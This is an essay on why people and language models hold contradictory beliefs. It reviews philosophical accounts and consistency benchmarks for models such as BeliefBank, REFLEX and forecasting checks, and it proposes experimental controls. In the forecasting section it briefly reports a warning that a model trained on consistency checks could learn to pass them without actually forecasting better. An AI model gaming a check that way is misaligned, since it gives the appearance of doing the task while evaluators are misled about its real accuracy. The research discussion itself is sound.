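The argument goes back to *Minimal Rationality* (1981), in which the philosopher Christopher Cherniak starts from the fact that people have limited time and mental capacity. If a theory required believers to remove every inconsistency, it would imply that no human being has beliefs. But a theory that let them keep every inconsistency would be useless for predicting what they do, because they might equally well act on the opposite of any belief they had. So to have beliefs, a person must remove some inconsistencies but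 not all. Trying to remove them all would even be irrational, since people have more urgent things to do.

*Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them* illustrates how hard it is to check beliefs for consistency. Suppose someone's beliefs are built from 100 basic propositions, each either true or false, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases. The beliefs are consistent only if they are all true together in at least one case. Checking every case at a million per second would take about 40 quadrillion years. Cleverer methods can skip most of the cases, but a person would still have to apply them to everything they believe whenever they learned something new.

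The three whale beliefs, however, have only eight combinations of true and false, and anyone who has all three in mind can see the conflict at once. The effort of checking explains why a mind can't compare all its beliefs with one another, but not why a particular person missed this conflict. Explaining that also requires an account of which beliefs people compare.

Cherniak explains contradictory beliefs by how memory works. People recall different beliefs in different situations, so two that conflict may never come to mind together. He therefore holds people to a stricter standard for beliefs that are active at the same time. Suppose someone has in mind both that their trumpet practice annoys the landlord and that they are practising now. It would be very odd for them not to expect the landlord to be annoyed. The failure would be much less surprising if they had not yet put the two thoughts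 together. Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer similarly suggest that people check and correct only the beliefs that are accessible at the time. *Accessibility* means how readily someone applies stored information to the question they are answering, and the question order in Study 1 was meant to change it.

### Separate stores of belief

Other theorists think that beliefs are divided into separate groups, or *fragments*, each of which guides a person on only some occasions. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* uses the standard example, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

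Egan compares Lewis's beliefs to an atlas, a metaphor borrowed from Yalcin. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis relies on one sensible map when he is on the train and on another when he is walking along Nassau Street. He never acts as if Princeton had an impossible layout, so Egan argues that describing him as having a single, inconsistent set of beliefs gets his behaviour wrong. A full description of the atlas has to include what is on each map and when Lewis uses it.

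For Egan, fragments may be only a useful way to model a believer, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that human memory is actually built this way. On their hypothesis, the mind automatically removes contradictions within a fragment but not between fragments, and new information normally changes only one fragment at a time. The mind organises fragments primarily by the setting in which a person learned something. For example, if you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café, you will recall it faster after a reminder of that café. When two conflicting fragments become active together, they merge, and the mind deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. They describe this last principle as speculative.

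Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw part of their evidence from a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth corrected this. Ten minutes later, over 90% of them could recall the correction, yet 90% still referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people had stored the claim and its correction in different fragments, and that questions about causes activated only the one containing the claim.

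Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that fragments explain nothing. They can't be the memory systems that psychologists recognise, because beliefs within one system can come to mind separately. A picture of an octopus, for example, may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, although one system stores facts about all kinds of animals. If a fragment is instead just a group of beliefs that guide behaviour in the same circumstances, then the claim that people act on a belief when its fragment is active means only that they act on it when they act on it. Psychologists could make the claim informative by finding out which circumstances bring which beliefs into use, but Norby thinks those findings would then explain the behaviour without any need for fragments.

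Egan accepts that if theorists may divide beliefs as finely as they like, they can fit a set of fragments to any behaviour, and he calls the search for limits urgent. Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer some limits. Their theory predicts that a reminder of one thing you learned in Bar Bert should make the other things you learned there easier to recall, even if they have nothing else in common. Norby's objection has much less force against a theory that makes predictions like this, though the theory could still be wrong. Egan raises one difficulty for it, a chess player who plays expertly while giving other players sincere but terrible advice. Two sets of beliefs seem to guide him at the same time and place, so the setting alone can't determine which set he uses.

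### How far the triplets decide between these accounts

The triplets are evidence that people can keep contradictory beliefs without a motive, since hardly anyone has a personal stake in whether whales have hair. They also suggest that people don't automatically make all their beliefs consistent. If people did, the order of the questions would have mattered less.

Sommer and Lombrozo also doubt that fragmentation can explain their results. If fragments follow topics, the three beliefs in a triplet should share a fragment and so be consistent. If every belief has its own fragment, the fragments explain nothing. They add that most fragmentation theories may be too undeveloped to make specific predictions about the triplets. But the argument about topics doesn't apply to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, which sorts beliefs first by where a person learned them. Someone may have learned in a classroom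 that mammals have hair and got their idea of a whale's skin at an aquarium. They may have learned the wrong month for the certification years before they heard about the storming of the Capitol. Sommer and Lombrozo didn't ask where people had learned these things, so their data can't test this version of the theory.

The two accounts also make the same predictions about the order of the questions and the revisions. On the accessibility account, people correct beliefs that they bring to mind together, and on Bendaña and Mandelbaum's, fragments that are active together merge. Hoek's theory, in which a person has to consider the questions as one, fits the results too. Bendaña and Mandelbaum even say there is no important difference between two stores that can only be open one at a time and a single store that can only be half reached, which would make much of the disagreement a matter of wording.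 They also admit they have no idea how to tell a bad search from badly organised storage.

The remaining question is whether beliefs become available in groups. An experimenter could teach people invented facts about an unfamiliar animal, with some facts taught in one room and the rest in another, and question them later in a third room. If the questions were worded identically and people's answers contradicted each other more often for facts from different rooms than for facts from the same room, that would support the view that beliefs are held in separate fragments.

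Both accounts have trouble explaining one result. Participants who got the target question first answered all three questions in a survey that took about three minutes, so they had just used the other two beliefs when they reached the third question. A fifth of them still contradicted themselves. Evidently, having just used a belief is not enough to make someone compare it with the next one. Both accounts need a more exact description of what it takes for beliefs to be accessible, or active, together.

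### Using the triplets on a language model

Nobody appears to have published a test of these triplets on language models. Among the closest studies, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found similar inconsistencies in the everyday reasoning of both. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave models arguments such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk". This tests whether a model can follow stated premises, but not whether it would connect facts it already has.

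The two orders would be easy to reproduce with a language model, and the ambiguity triplets would make a useful control. A tester could improve on the design by giving both orders to the same model in fresh contexts. Sommer and Lombrozo had to give the two orders to different people, because people can't forget questions they have already answered.

The main difference between testing people and testing models is memory between questions. A person who reaches the third question only partly remembers the first, and that memory is fading. A model has the exact text of the first question within one conversation and none of it in a fresh context, so neither setup matches the human experiment. If the tester asks the target question first in a single conversation, the model's "no" about whales is still in the text when it answers the question about mammals, and it may give a later answer that fits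 its earlier one. Asking each question in a fresh context prevents this, but it isolates the answers more completely than any survey of people could.

The "I don't know" option is just as easy to add, but models may not use it as people do. Sommer and Lombrozo relied on people to recognise when they were guessing, whereas a model's use of the option may depend more on how its developers trained it to express doubt. Sommer and Lombrozo also coded any triplet with an "I don't know" as consistent, so a model that often chose the option would look consistent whatever its other answers were. The tester should report those triplets separately and ask each question many times to see whether the other answers are stable.

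A tester can also show a model its three answers and let it revise them. The offer may itself suggest that something is wrong, so the tester should make it after consistent answers too, as Sommer and Lombrozo did with people. A model's revision would mean less than a person's, because it changes only the text of that conversation, and the next fresh context starts from the same model. Sommer and Lombrozo didn't question their participants again later, however, so their study doesn't show how long people's revisions last. Asking whether the answer or the question was at fault transfers least well to models. A model will readily pick one, but its choice is another response to a prompt, and a tester would need separate evidence that it reflects how the model arrived at the first answer.

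## Testing consistency by asking each question separately

Researchers often test a language model for consistency by asking logically linked questions, each in a fresh context, and checking the answers against a rule such as "if a swallow is a bird, it is not a fish". This doesn't require an answer key, because if the model says that a swallow is a bird and also that it is a fish, at least one answer must be wrong.

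*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a transcript in which a question-answering system replied that oxygen is colourless, that its colour is blue, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. Anyone who reads the four replies together can see that they conflict, but it is harder to measure how often a model contradicts itself.

### The violation rate

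Most rules in these tests have the form "if A, then B". Kassner and colleagues score a model by its violation rate, which for such rules is:

violation rate = (rules where the model accepts A and rejects B) ÷ (rules where the model accepts A)

They report consistency, which is one minus this rate.

The denominator leaves out rules whose condition the model rejects, because counting them can make a model look more consistent just for rejecting more conditions. Suppose that, out of 100 rules, one model accepts the condition of 80 and then rejects the conclusion of 16 of those, while another accepts only 10 conditions and then rejects 5 of the conclusions. The second model breaks fewer of all 100 rules (5% against 16%) but far more of the rules whose condition it accepts (50% against 20%). A model that rejected every condition would break no rules, but its conditional rate would be 0 ÷ 0, which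 is rightly undefined because the test would have shown nothing about its consistency.

A model can also do well by agreeing with everything, since it accepts every conclusion. To catch this, the tester needs rules with negative conclusions, such as the one about birds and fish.

Catching a model that denies everything is harder. Kassner and colleagues added backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or …", to discourage the solution that everything is false. These rules catch a model that says X has a tail but denies that it is any animal that could have one. But a model that also denied that X has a tail would still violate no rule. The tester can catch it only with a rule that applies when the model answers no, such as requiring it to accept the negation of any statement it rejects.

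### BeliefBank

Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw, a question-answering model, on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. They checked its answers against 2,612 rules, made up of 1,836 implications and two rules for each of 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories. Macaw's answers broke 27.5% of the rules that applied. The model strongly tended to answer yes, even to false statements such as "A poodle is a bathroom." It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

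They then added a program that changes answers to reduce the conflict between them. Every rule has a weight, and the penalty for overturning an answer is larger if Macaw was confident in it. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Denying that it is a plant would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the program changed the vertebrate answer to false instead. Overall, the program cut the violation rate to 4.0% and raised accuracy, measured by F1, from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of true statements that a system accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true.

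The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the statements by hand and derived the other labels with their rules. The program made Macaw's answers fit the same rules, so it was likely to bring them closer to the answer key. It could also overturn correct answers. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and enough weak rules linking such traits to cats added up to reverse its answer.

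### A repair layer that uses the model's own rules

A later system, REFLEX, gets its rules from the model instead of from people. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, describe how it treats a multiple-choice question:

1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. The model writes premises that would together entail the statement.
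3. The system asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises really imply the statement.
4. It repeats this for the premises themselves, up to a fixed depth, and adds the negation of every statement.
5. A solver finds the cheapest set of changes that removes as much of the conflict as possible.

In the ice example, the model accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. It still denied the conclusion. This is the same pattern as denying that whales have hair while accepting both premises, except that here the model also accepted the inference. The solver corrected the answer to yes.

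Kassner and colleagues added this layer to Entailer, a model with 11 billion parameters, and tested it on three sets of mainly science questions.

| Question set | Violation rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 13.0% | 3.9% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 11.8% | 4.1% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 14.3% | 3.4% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX removed most of the contradictions, but accuracy hardly changed. The solver relies only on the model's confidence, so it can remove a contradiction by rejecting the true statement. Entailer gave high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed its correct answer that deltas don't always provide fresh water. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, they traced about 30% to false beliefs that the solver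 had failed to correct and about 30% to a missing rule. BeliefBank's rules added outside knowledge about animals and plants, which REFLEX lacks, and this may be another reason why only BeliefBank became much more accurate. Neither system changes the original model, so it remains unclear whether the repaired beliefs are the model's.

BeliefBank used different models and different rules, so the drop from 27.5% there to 12–14% here doesn't measure progress between 2021 and 2023.

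### Conceptual consistency

Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, dropped the requirement of a logical link and studied whether a model's knowledge of background facts predicts whether it will answer a related question correctly. For example, knowing that trees grow on mountains but not on tundra helps in judging whether a mountain's peak usually rises above the tree line, although these facts don't entail an answer.

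Sahu and colleagues took their main questions from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and their background facts from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts. They used a template to turn each fact into a yes-or-no question. Small versions of the OPT models tended to answer yes whatever the question, which made them look better informed than larger ones, so the researchers paired every true fact with a false one. They also put each question in several wordings and took the answer the model gave the highest probability.

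Their score is the average precision of the prediction, which is high if the questions with the best-known background are also the ones the model gets right. Across ten models with up to 66 billion parameters, the score was low but generally rose with size, though not from the 30-billion to the 66-billion-parameter OPT model.

Some of that rise would have happened even if background knowledge predicted nothing. In that case, the average precision would about equal the share of main questions that the model answers correctly, such as 0.3 for a model that gets 30% right. Larger models answered more questions correctly, so they started from a higher baseline. A tester comparing models of different sizes would have to subtract that baseline.

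### Yes-or-no contradictions in a 2026 model

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested two recent systems: Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model released in August 2026, and Jev, a system from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the task was to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to say whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, a no or no clear answer to a research question. For every label, Li and colleagues asked in separate requests whether the label applied and whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions.

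In 196 of those pairs, about 41%, Qwen's more probable first word was "no" both times. It was "yes" both times in only 4. A test that required only that a model reject the negation of any statement it accepts would have caught the 4 pairs and missed the 196, because that rule applies only after a "yes".

Li and colleagues also asked Qwen to write out a probability instead of reading one from its first word. It then favoured both a statement and its negation in 47 pairs and neither in 10. The same model erred in opposite directions depending on how they read its answer, so a violation rate depends on both the model and how it is questioned. Jev contradicted itself least, in 32 pairs, and in 31 of those it said yes to both the statement and its negation.

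### What probability theory requires

A yes-or-no test treats a model that is 51% sure of an answer the same as one that is 99% sure. If the tester has the model's probabilities, logical relations between answers become numerical constraints on those probabilities.

| Relation | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A entails B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| A statement and its negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Exactly one of A, B and C is true | P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 |
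| A and B together entail C | P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 |

The first constraint holds because B is true in every case where A is. The last takes one more step. If A and B together entail C, then C can be false only where A is false or B is false. The probability that C is false is therefore at most the sum of those two probabilities:

1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A)) + (1 − P(B))

Rearranging this gives the bound in the table. Each premise lowers the bound by its probability of being false, so an argument with many premises constrains its conclusion only weakly. With ten premises at probability 0.95 each, the conclusion's probability must be at least 0.5, but at 0.9 each it can be as low as 0.

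Some testers use a stricter condition than the bound in the table. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models from scratch on an artificial language about the order of 200 objects, in which "a comes before b" and "b comes before c" entail "a comes before c". They found that the models' probabilities were incoherent at first and became more coherent as the models trained on text they had generated themselves. One of their measures requires P(C) to be at least P(A) × P(B), which they point out is an extra condition and not a rule of probability. Suppose the only possible orders are c, a, b and b, c, a, each equally likely. Each premise then has a probability of 0.5, and the conclusion is certainly false. The product condition requires the conclusion to have a probability of at least 0.25, although the bound in the table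 allows 0.

### Contradictions that coherent probabilities allow

A model can give contradictory answers even when its probabilities obey all these constraints. One cause is sampling. Let A entail B, and suppose that a model says yes to each question with probability 0.9. This is coherent, because P(A) doesn't exceed P(B). The tester asks each question once, in its own fresh context, so the two answers are independent samples. The chance of getting yes to A and no to B is

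0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The rule applies only in the 90% of cases where the model says yes to A, so the violation rate is 0.09 ÷ 0.9, or 10%. The rate could be zero if one draw determined both answers, as when someone pictures a single situation and answers both questions about it, but separate conversations don't share a draw.

More samples help, but the tester needs many. With 100 fresh contexts for each question, the standard error is 0.03 for each estimate and about 0.04 for the difference between them, so P(A) would have to exceed P(B) by 8 or 9 percentage points before sampling noise became an unlikely explanation.

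The other cause is the cut-off at which a tester counts a statement as accepted. Suppose a model gives two premises a probability of 0.9 each. The bound then lets their conclusion go as low as 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If the cut-off is 0.85, a model that gives the conclusion 0.8 accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Its beliefs, as the tester has defined them, are therefore not closed, even though its probabilities are coherent. The model is right to withhold the conclusion, because two separate 10% risks of error can add up to 20%.

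Taking the model's most probable answer removes the sampling noise but introduces a cut-off of 0.5. If two premises each have a probability of 0.7, the conclusion they entail may coherently have a probability of 0.4. The most probable answers are then yes, yes and no, which is the pattern that logic rules out. The tester can be sure that this pattern reflects incoherent probabilities only if the two premises average more than 0.75, because a coherent probability for the conclusion must then be above 0.5.

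Rules with a single premise don't have this problem. If A entails B, B is at least as probable as A and passes any cut-off that A passes. Most of BeliefBank's implications have one premise, so cut-offs can't explain Macaw's failures, although sensible exceptions to the rules might explain a few of them. REFLEX's rules usually combine several premises, so some of the violations in the table above may have come from coherent probabilities.

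### Tests of the probability rules in 2026

Li and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for a label and its negation summed to one. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when they took the probability from its first word and by 0.122 when Qwen wrote its probability out. For example, when the question was whether one sentence entailed another, Qwen's first-word probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". To see how much of the error was noise, they sent every Jev request twice. The variation between repeats would by itself produce an error of about 0.013 in a coherent system, a fifth of the 0.064 they found for Jev.

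Jev did worse with three alternatives than with two. Its probabilities for an item's three labels should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.14 on average because it gave each label a slightly too high probability. Qwen's added up to 0.71. Both systems did better on entailment. If one label applies, another does not, so the probability that the first applies can't be higher than the probability that the second doesn't. Jev broke this constraint by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of the checks, and Qwen's first-word reading did so in 14.5%.

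Stronger models may do better than Qwen, which is fairly small and which Li and colleagues tested with its reasoning switched off. They cite a comparison with human judges by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed almost exactly to one. Even perfect sums wouldn't show that a model's answers are accurate, because a system that gave every label a probability of one third and every negated label two thirds, whatever the item, would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks.

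Part of Jev's apparent incoherence may be sensitivity to wording. With three labels, "not X" and "either Y or Z" mean the same thing, but Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as the sum of its probabilities differed from one. Li and colleagues had no control that would separate sensitivity to wording from incoherence.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, did include such a control. They studied simulations in which language models play people who influence one another's opinions. Each simulated person sees a claim, the probability they last gave it, and the probabilities their neighbours gave it, and then reports a new probability. Imel and Qi sent the same situation again with the claim and the probabilities reversed. For example, if the first request was about a token being red, the second was about it being blue, the only other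 possibility, and every 0.7 in the prompt became 0.3. The two reported probabilities should sum to one.

Imel and Qi tested three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 2,304 situations from a running simulation, the probabilities Qwen3-4B reported summed to 1.18 on average. In 24 invented scenarios with exactly two possible outcomes, all three models gave probabilities that didn't sum to 1. The discrepancy was two to ten times as large as the change in their answers when Imel and Qi reworded the claim, so sensitivity to wording can't account for most of the failure in these models.

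Individual pairs vary a good deal around these averages. When the prompt included evidence about which outcome had occurred, 215 of Qwen3-4B's 288 pairs summed to exactly one, so the remaining quarter accounted for all of the average deviation from one. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. On 48 real claims that fact-checkers had examined, Qwen3-4B's reports summed to 1.19 on average, but the average distance of each pair's sum from one was 0.33.

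Imel and Qi use an example to distinguish incoherence from sampling noise. Suppose a model reports a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, for both a claim and its opposite. The reports for each average 0.5, so the averages sum to 1. But two single reports sum to 0.4 a quarter of the time, to 1.6 another quarter, and to 1 otherwise, so they miss 1 by an average of 0.3. To find out whether the failures they saw came from incoherence or noise, Imel and Qi drew 80 reports for each request in six of the scenarios. For Llama-3.2-3B with evidence in the prompt, the sums of single reports missed 1 by 0.184 and the sums of averages missed it by 0.168, so hardly any of the failure was noise.

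### Consistency checks for forecasts

Forecasting is a natural use for these tests, because nobody can check a forecast about 2028 against the outcome yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks and applied them to models from that year. They collected questions from prediction markets and news articles, used GPT-4o to write logically linked versions, and asked the models for a separate forecast on each.

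They measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could make from it. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. A trader who sells it a one-dollar bet on each at those prices collects $1.10 and has to pay out exactly $1, whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues use a more elaborate market, in which the trader's guaranteed profit from probabilities *p* for a claim and *n* for its negation is

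V = −2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

This measure is zero when *p* and *n* sum to one. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, and they count any value at or above that as a violation. The pair 0.95 and 0.15 also sums to 1.10 but gives about 0.03, because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

The table shows five of the ten checks. The violation figures are for OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. The correlations are between a forecaster's inconsistency and its Brier score, which is the average squared gap between its forecasts and what happened. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. In each cell, the first figure is for the market questions and the second is for the news questions.

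| Check | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| If A entails B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P(A and B) lies between its bounds | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The entailment check is easier to pass by chance than the negation check, so o1-mini's results don't show that it handled entailment better. The negation check requires two numbers to match closely, while the entailment check only requires them to be in the right order, which would happen half the time if a forecaster picked its numbers at random. A fair comparison would measure the results on each check against what guessing achieves.

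The check on conditional probabilities correlated best with accuracy. Some correlation was likely anyway, because better models tend to be better at everything. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on a general knowledge test and got 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The conditional check's correlations were clearly higher, though the study tested few forecasters. The check is also harder to pass with uninformative answers. A forecaster that says 50% to everything passes the first four checks in the table but fails the last, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

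As with REFLEX, making the answers consistent didn't make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on a chosen check. The adjusted forecasts did better on that check, but they didn't reliably do better on the other checks or predict what happened more accurately. They warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better.

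### What separate questions leave out

In all these tests, the model answers each question without seeing the ones linked to it, so the results can't show how its answers would change if the tester raised a linked question first. Two models could each break 20% of the applicable rules even if one would correct nearly all its mistakes when shown the premise questions and the other would repeat them.

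In a part of the BeliefBank experiment that comes closer to this question, Kassner and colleagues put three of the system's earlier answers in front of each new question. Macaw had answered that swallows have gills, but it answered no when the prompt stated that swallows are not fish. Consistency rose from 72.5% to 81.0% when the earlier answers were relevant to the new question. It was 72.3% with randomly chosen answers about the same animal or plant, so mentioning the topic was not enough. However, these prompts stated answers instead of raising questions, and wrong answers in the prompt could also change Macaw's output. When the prompt stated that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw no longer answered correctly that a poodle is a dog.

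Li and colleagues raised linked questions without answering them by sending Jev all ten questions about an item in one request. Its answers differed from those it gave to separate requests by 0.0116 on average, no more than the 0.0118 by which they varied when the same request was sent twice. Raising the linked questions therefore had no detectable effect, but this may be because Jev processes each question in a request without access to the others. TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev works.

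## What changes when the related question is in the prompt

A model might say in a fresh context that whales have no hair, but say that they do when first asked two questions about mammals. The questions may have led it to use a fact it already had. This explanation matters most to a researcher who wants to know what the model believes, but the change could have other causes. The table lists five possible causes, each with a control that helps distinguish it from the others.

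| Cause | What happens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The mention of mammals makes a stored fact accessible | Pose the premise questions but leave them unanswered |
| Commitment | An answer already in the conversation pulls on the next one, right or wrong | Put a wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn |
| Acceptance | The model reasons from a statement in the prompt that nothing supports | State an invented premise, then give the same words marked as unverified |
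| Changed reading | "Have hair" now seems to include a few bristles | Spell out the intended reading in every prompt |
| Added text | A longer prompt gives the model more computation before it answers, or distracts it | Replace the related material with neutral filler of the same length |

Testing the effect of a related question usually takes more than one control. Adding the question without an answer lengthens the prompt as well as raising the topic, so the tester also needs a prompt with filler text instead. Forcing a wrong answer to the question also raises the topic, so the tester has to compare the result with that of forcing a right answer.

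### Facts that the model supplies first

The oldest of these experiments ask the model for relevant facts before the target question. In *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, Yu, An and Schubert (2024) had one copy of a model list information relevant to a question, then pasted the list into the user's message to a second copy, which answered the question. They tested this on 100 questions they wrote about materials, such as whether a trash can or a war flag is less likely to contain a material found in dental braces, and on three published sets of common-sense and science questions. The table gives the average accuracy of three models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

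| Prompt | Materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 58.7% | 76.9% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Model lists facts, then answers in the same conversation | 59.7% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 83.1% |
| Same, with the facts copied into the user's second message | 64.0% | 75.2% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| Facts pasted into a fresh context | 67.7% | 77.7% | 76.4% | 88.3% |

The prompt in the second row comes closest to raising a question and letting the model answer it. It did no better than asking directly on the materials questions, and it did worse on two of the other sets. Similar facts helped more when they came from the user. If only recall were at work, it shouldn't have mattered much whether the facts were in the user's turn or the model's. The gains were also small. On the 300 materials questions, the best prompt produced 27 more correct answers than asking directly.

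Yu and colleagues had no filler condition, and the first copy of the model saw the target question, so its list could include the answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Thinking to Recall*. They gave factual questions that need no multi-step reasoning to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. In one condition they replaced the reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On the first set, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

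Filler alone can therefore raise accuracy as much as Yu and colleagues' whole procedure did. It may not explain their result, because earlier researchers found no benefit from filler in older models. But without a filler condition, a tester can't tell whether a current model's improvement comes from recall or from extra computation.

Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that restated the question or gave away an answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless strings of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it gave a wrong name, and with filler it named the seventh king, but with a list of facts about the other kings it answered correctly. This is good evidence for recall, but of a different kind from the whale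 example. The facts about the other kings helped the model find the tenth king's name but don't entail it, whereas premises about mammals would let the model work out the answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by separating facts a model has stored from facts it has not. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model had failed to give directly, but only 5–15% of the facts it had not stored. More varied guessing could explain some recovery in both groups, but is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Inference from other stored facts could explain part of the difference, but Calderon and colleagues think it is unlikely to be the main cause because the questions were simple enough to answer without it.

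Recalled facts can also lower accuracy when they are false. On the first question set, Gemini's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. Some of these rates came from as few as ten attempts, and the resulting noise lowers the slope even if false facts have no effect, so the real effect may be smaller.

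### A question left unanswered

An unanswered premise question is the best test of recall because it gives the model no fact to use and no earlier answer to stay consistent with. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind, using Jev, a decision system that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev chose between two options in requests that also contained either 1 to 128 unrelated questions or a question about one of the options. The average probability of an option changed by less than 0.0006 in every condition. Changing the list of options did affect the answers.

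This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for ten linked questions, and makes it more likely that Jev handles each question separately. An ordinary language model processes the target question together with all the text before it, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary models.

There appears to be no equally direct test on ordinary language models. Such a test would need at least three prompts: the target question alone, the target after two unrelated questions, and the target after the two premise questions, with an instruction to answer only the last question. If the third prompt changed the answer and the second didn't, the premise questions would have either led the model to recall relevant facts or changed how it read the target question. The tester would also have to switch off written reasoning, because the model might answer the premise questions in it.

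### An earlier answer in the model's own turn

Once the model has answered the premise question, it can become committed to that answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated this effect by writing the first answer for the model. The study used 120 entities, such as chess, and six yes-or-no questions about each. Each conversation had one question, an inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and a second question about the same entity. The two versions of a conversation differed only in that one-token reply, which kept the topic and the amount of text constant.

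Changing the inserted answer to the first question from no to yes moved the probability of a yes to the second by 0.06 to 0.22 on average in 21 of the 22 open-weight models, and by 0.71 in the other, one of the smallest. Surprisingly, in 15 models, a yes to the first question lowered the probability of a yes to the second more often than it raised it.

A yes to one question can reasonably make a yes to another less likely. If chess is a sport, for example, it is perhaps less likely to be mainly a hobby. But in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer moved the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs when the prompt asked it to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt asked it to be a helpful assistant. The questions meant the same under both prompts, so their logical relations can't explain the reversal. A tester therefore can't assume that committing to one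 answer always makes the next agree with it. Armstrong compared prompts where the first answer was yes with prompts where it was no, not with prompts that left out the first question, so these figures measure the effect of the answer and not of raising the question.

Commitment is easier to recognise when the tester asks the same question twice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and often added advice that supposedly came from another model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first one was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible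 answer.

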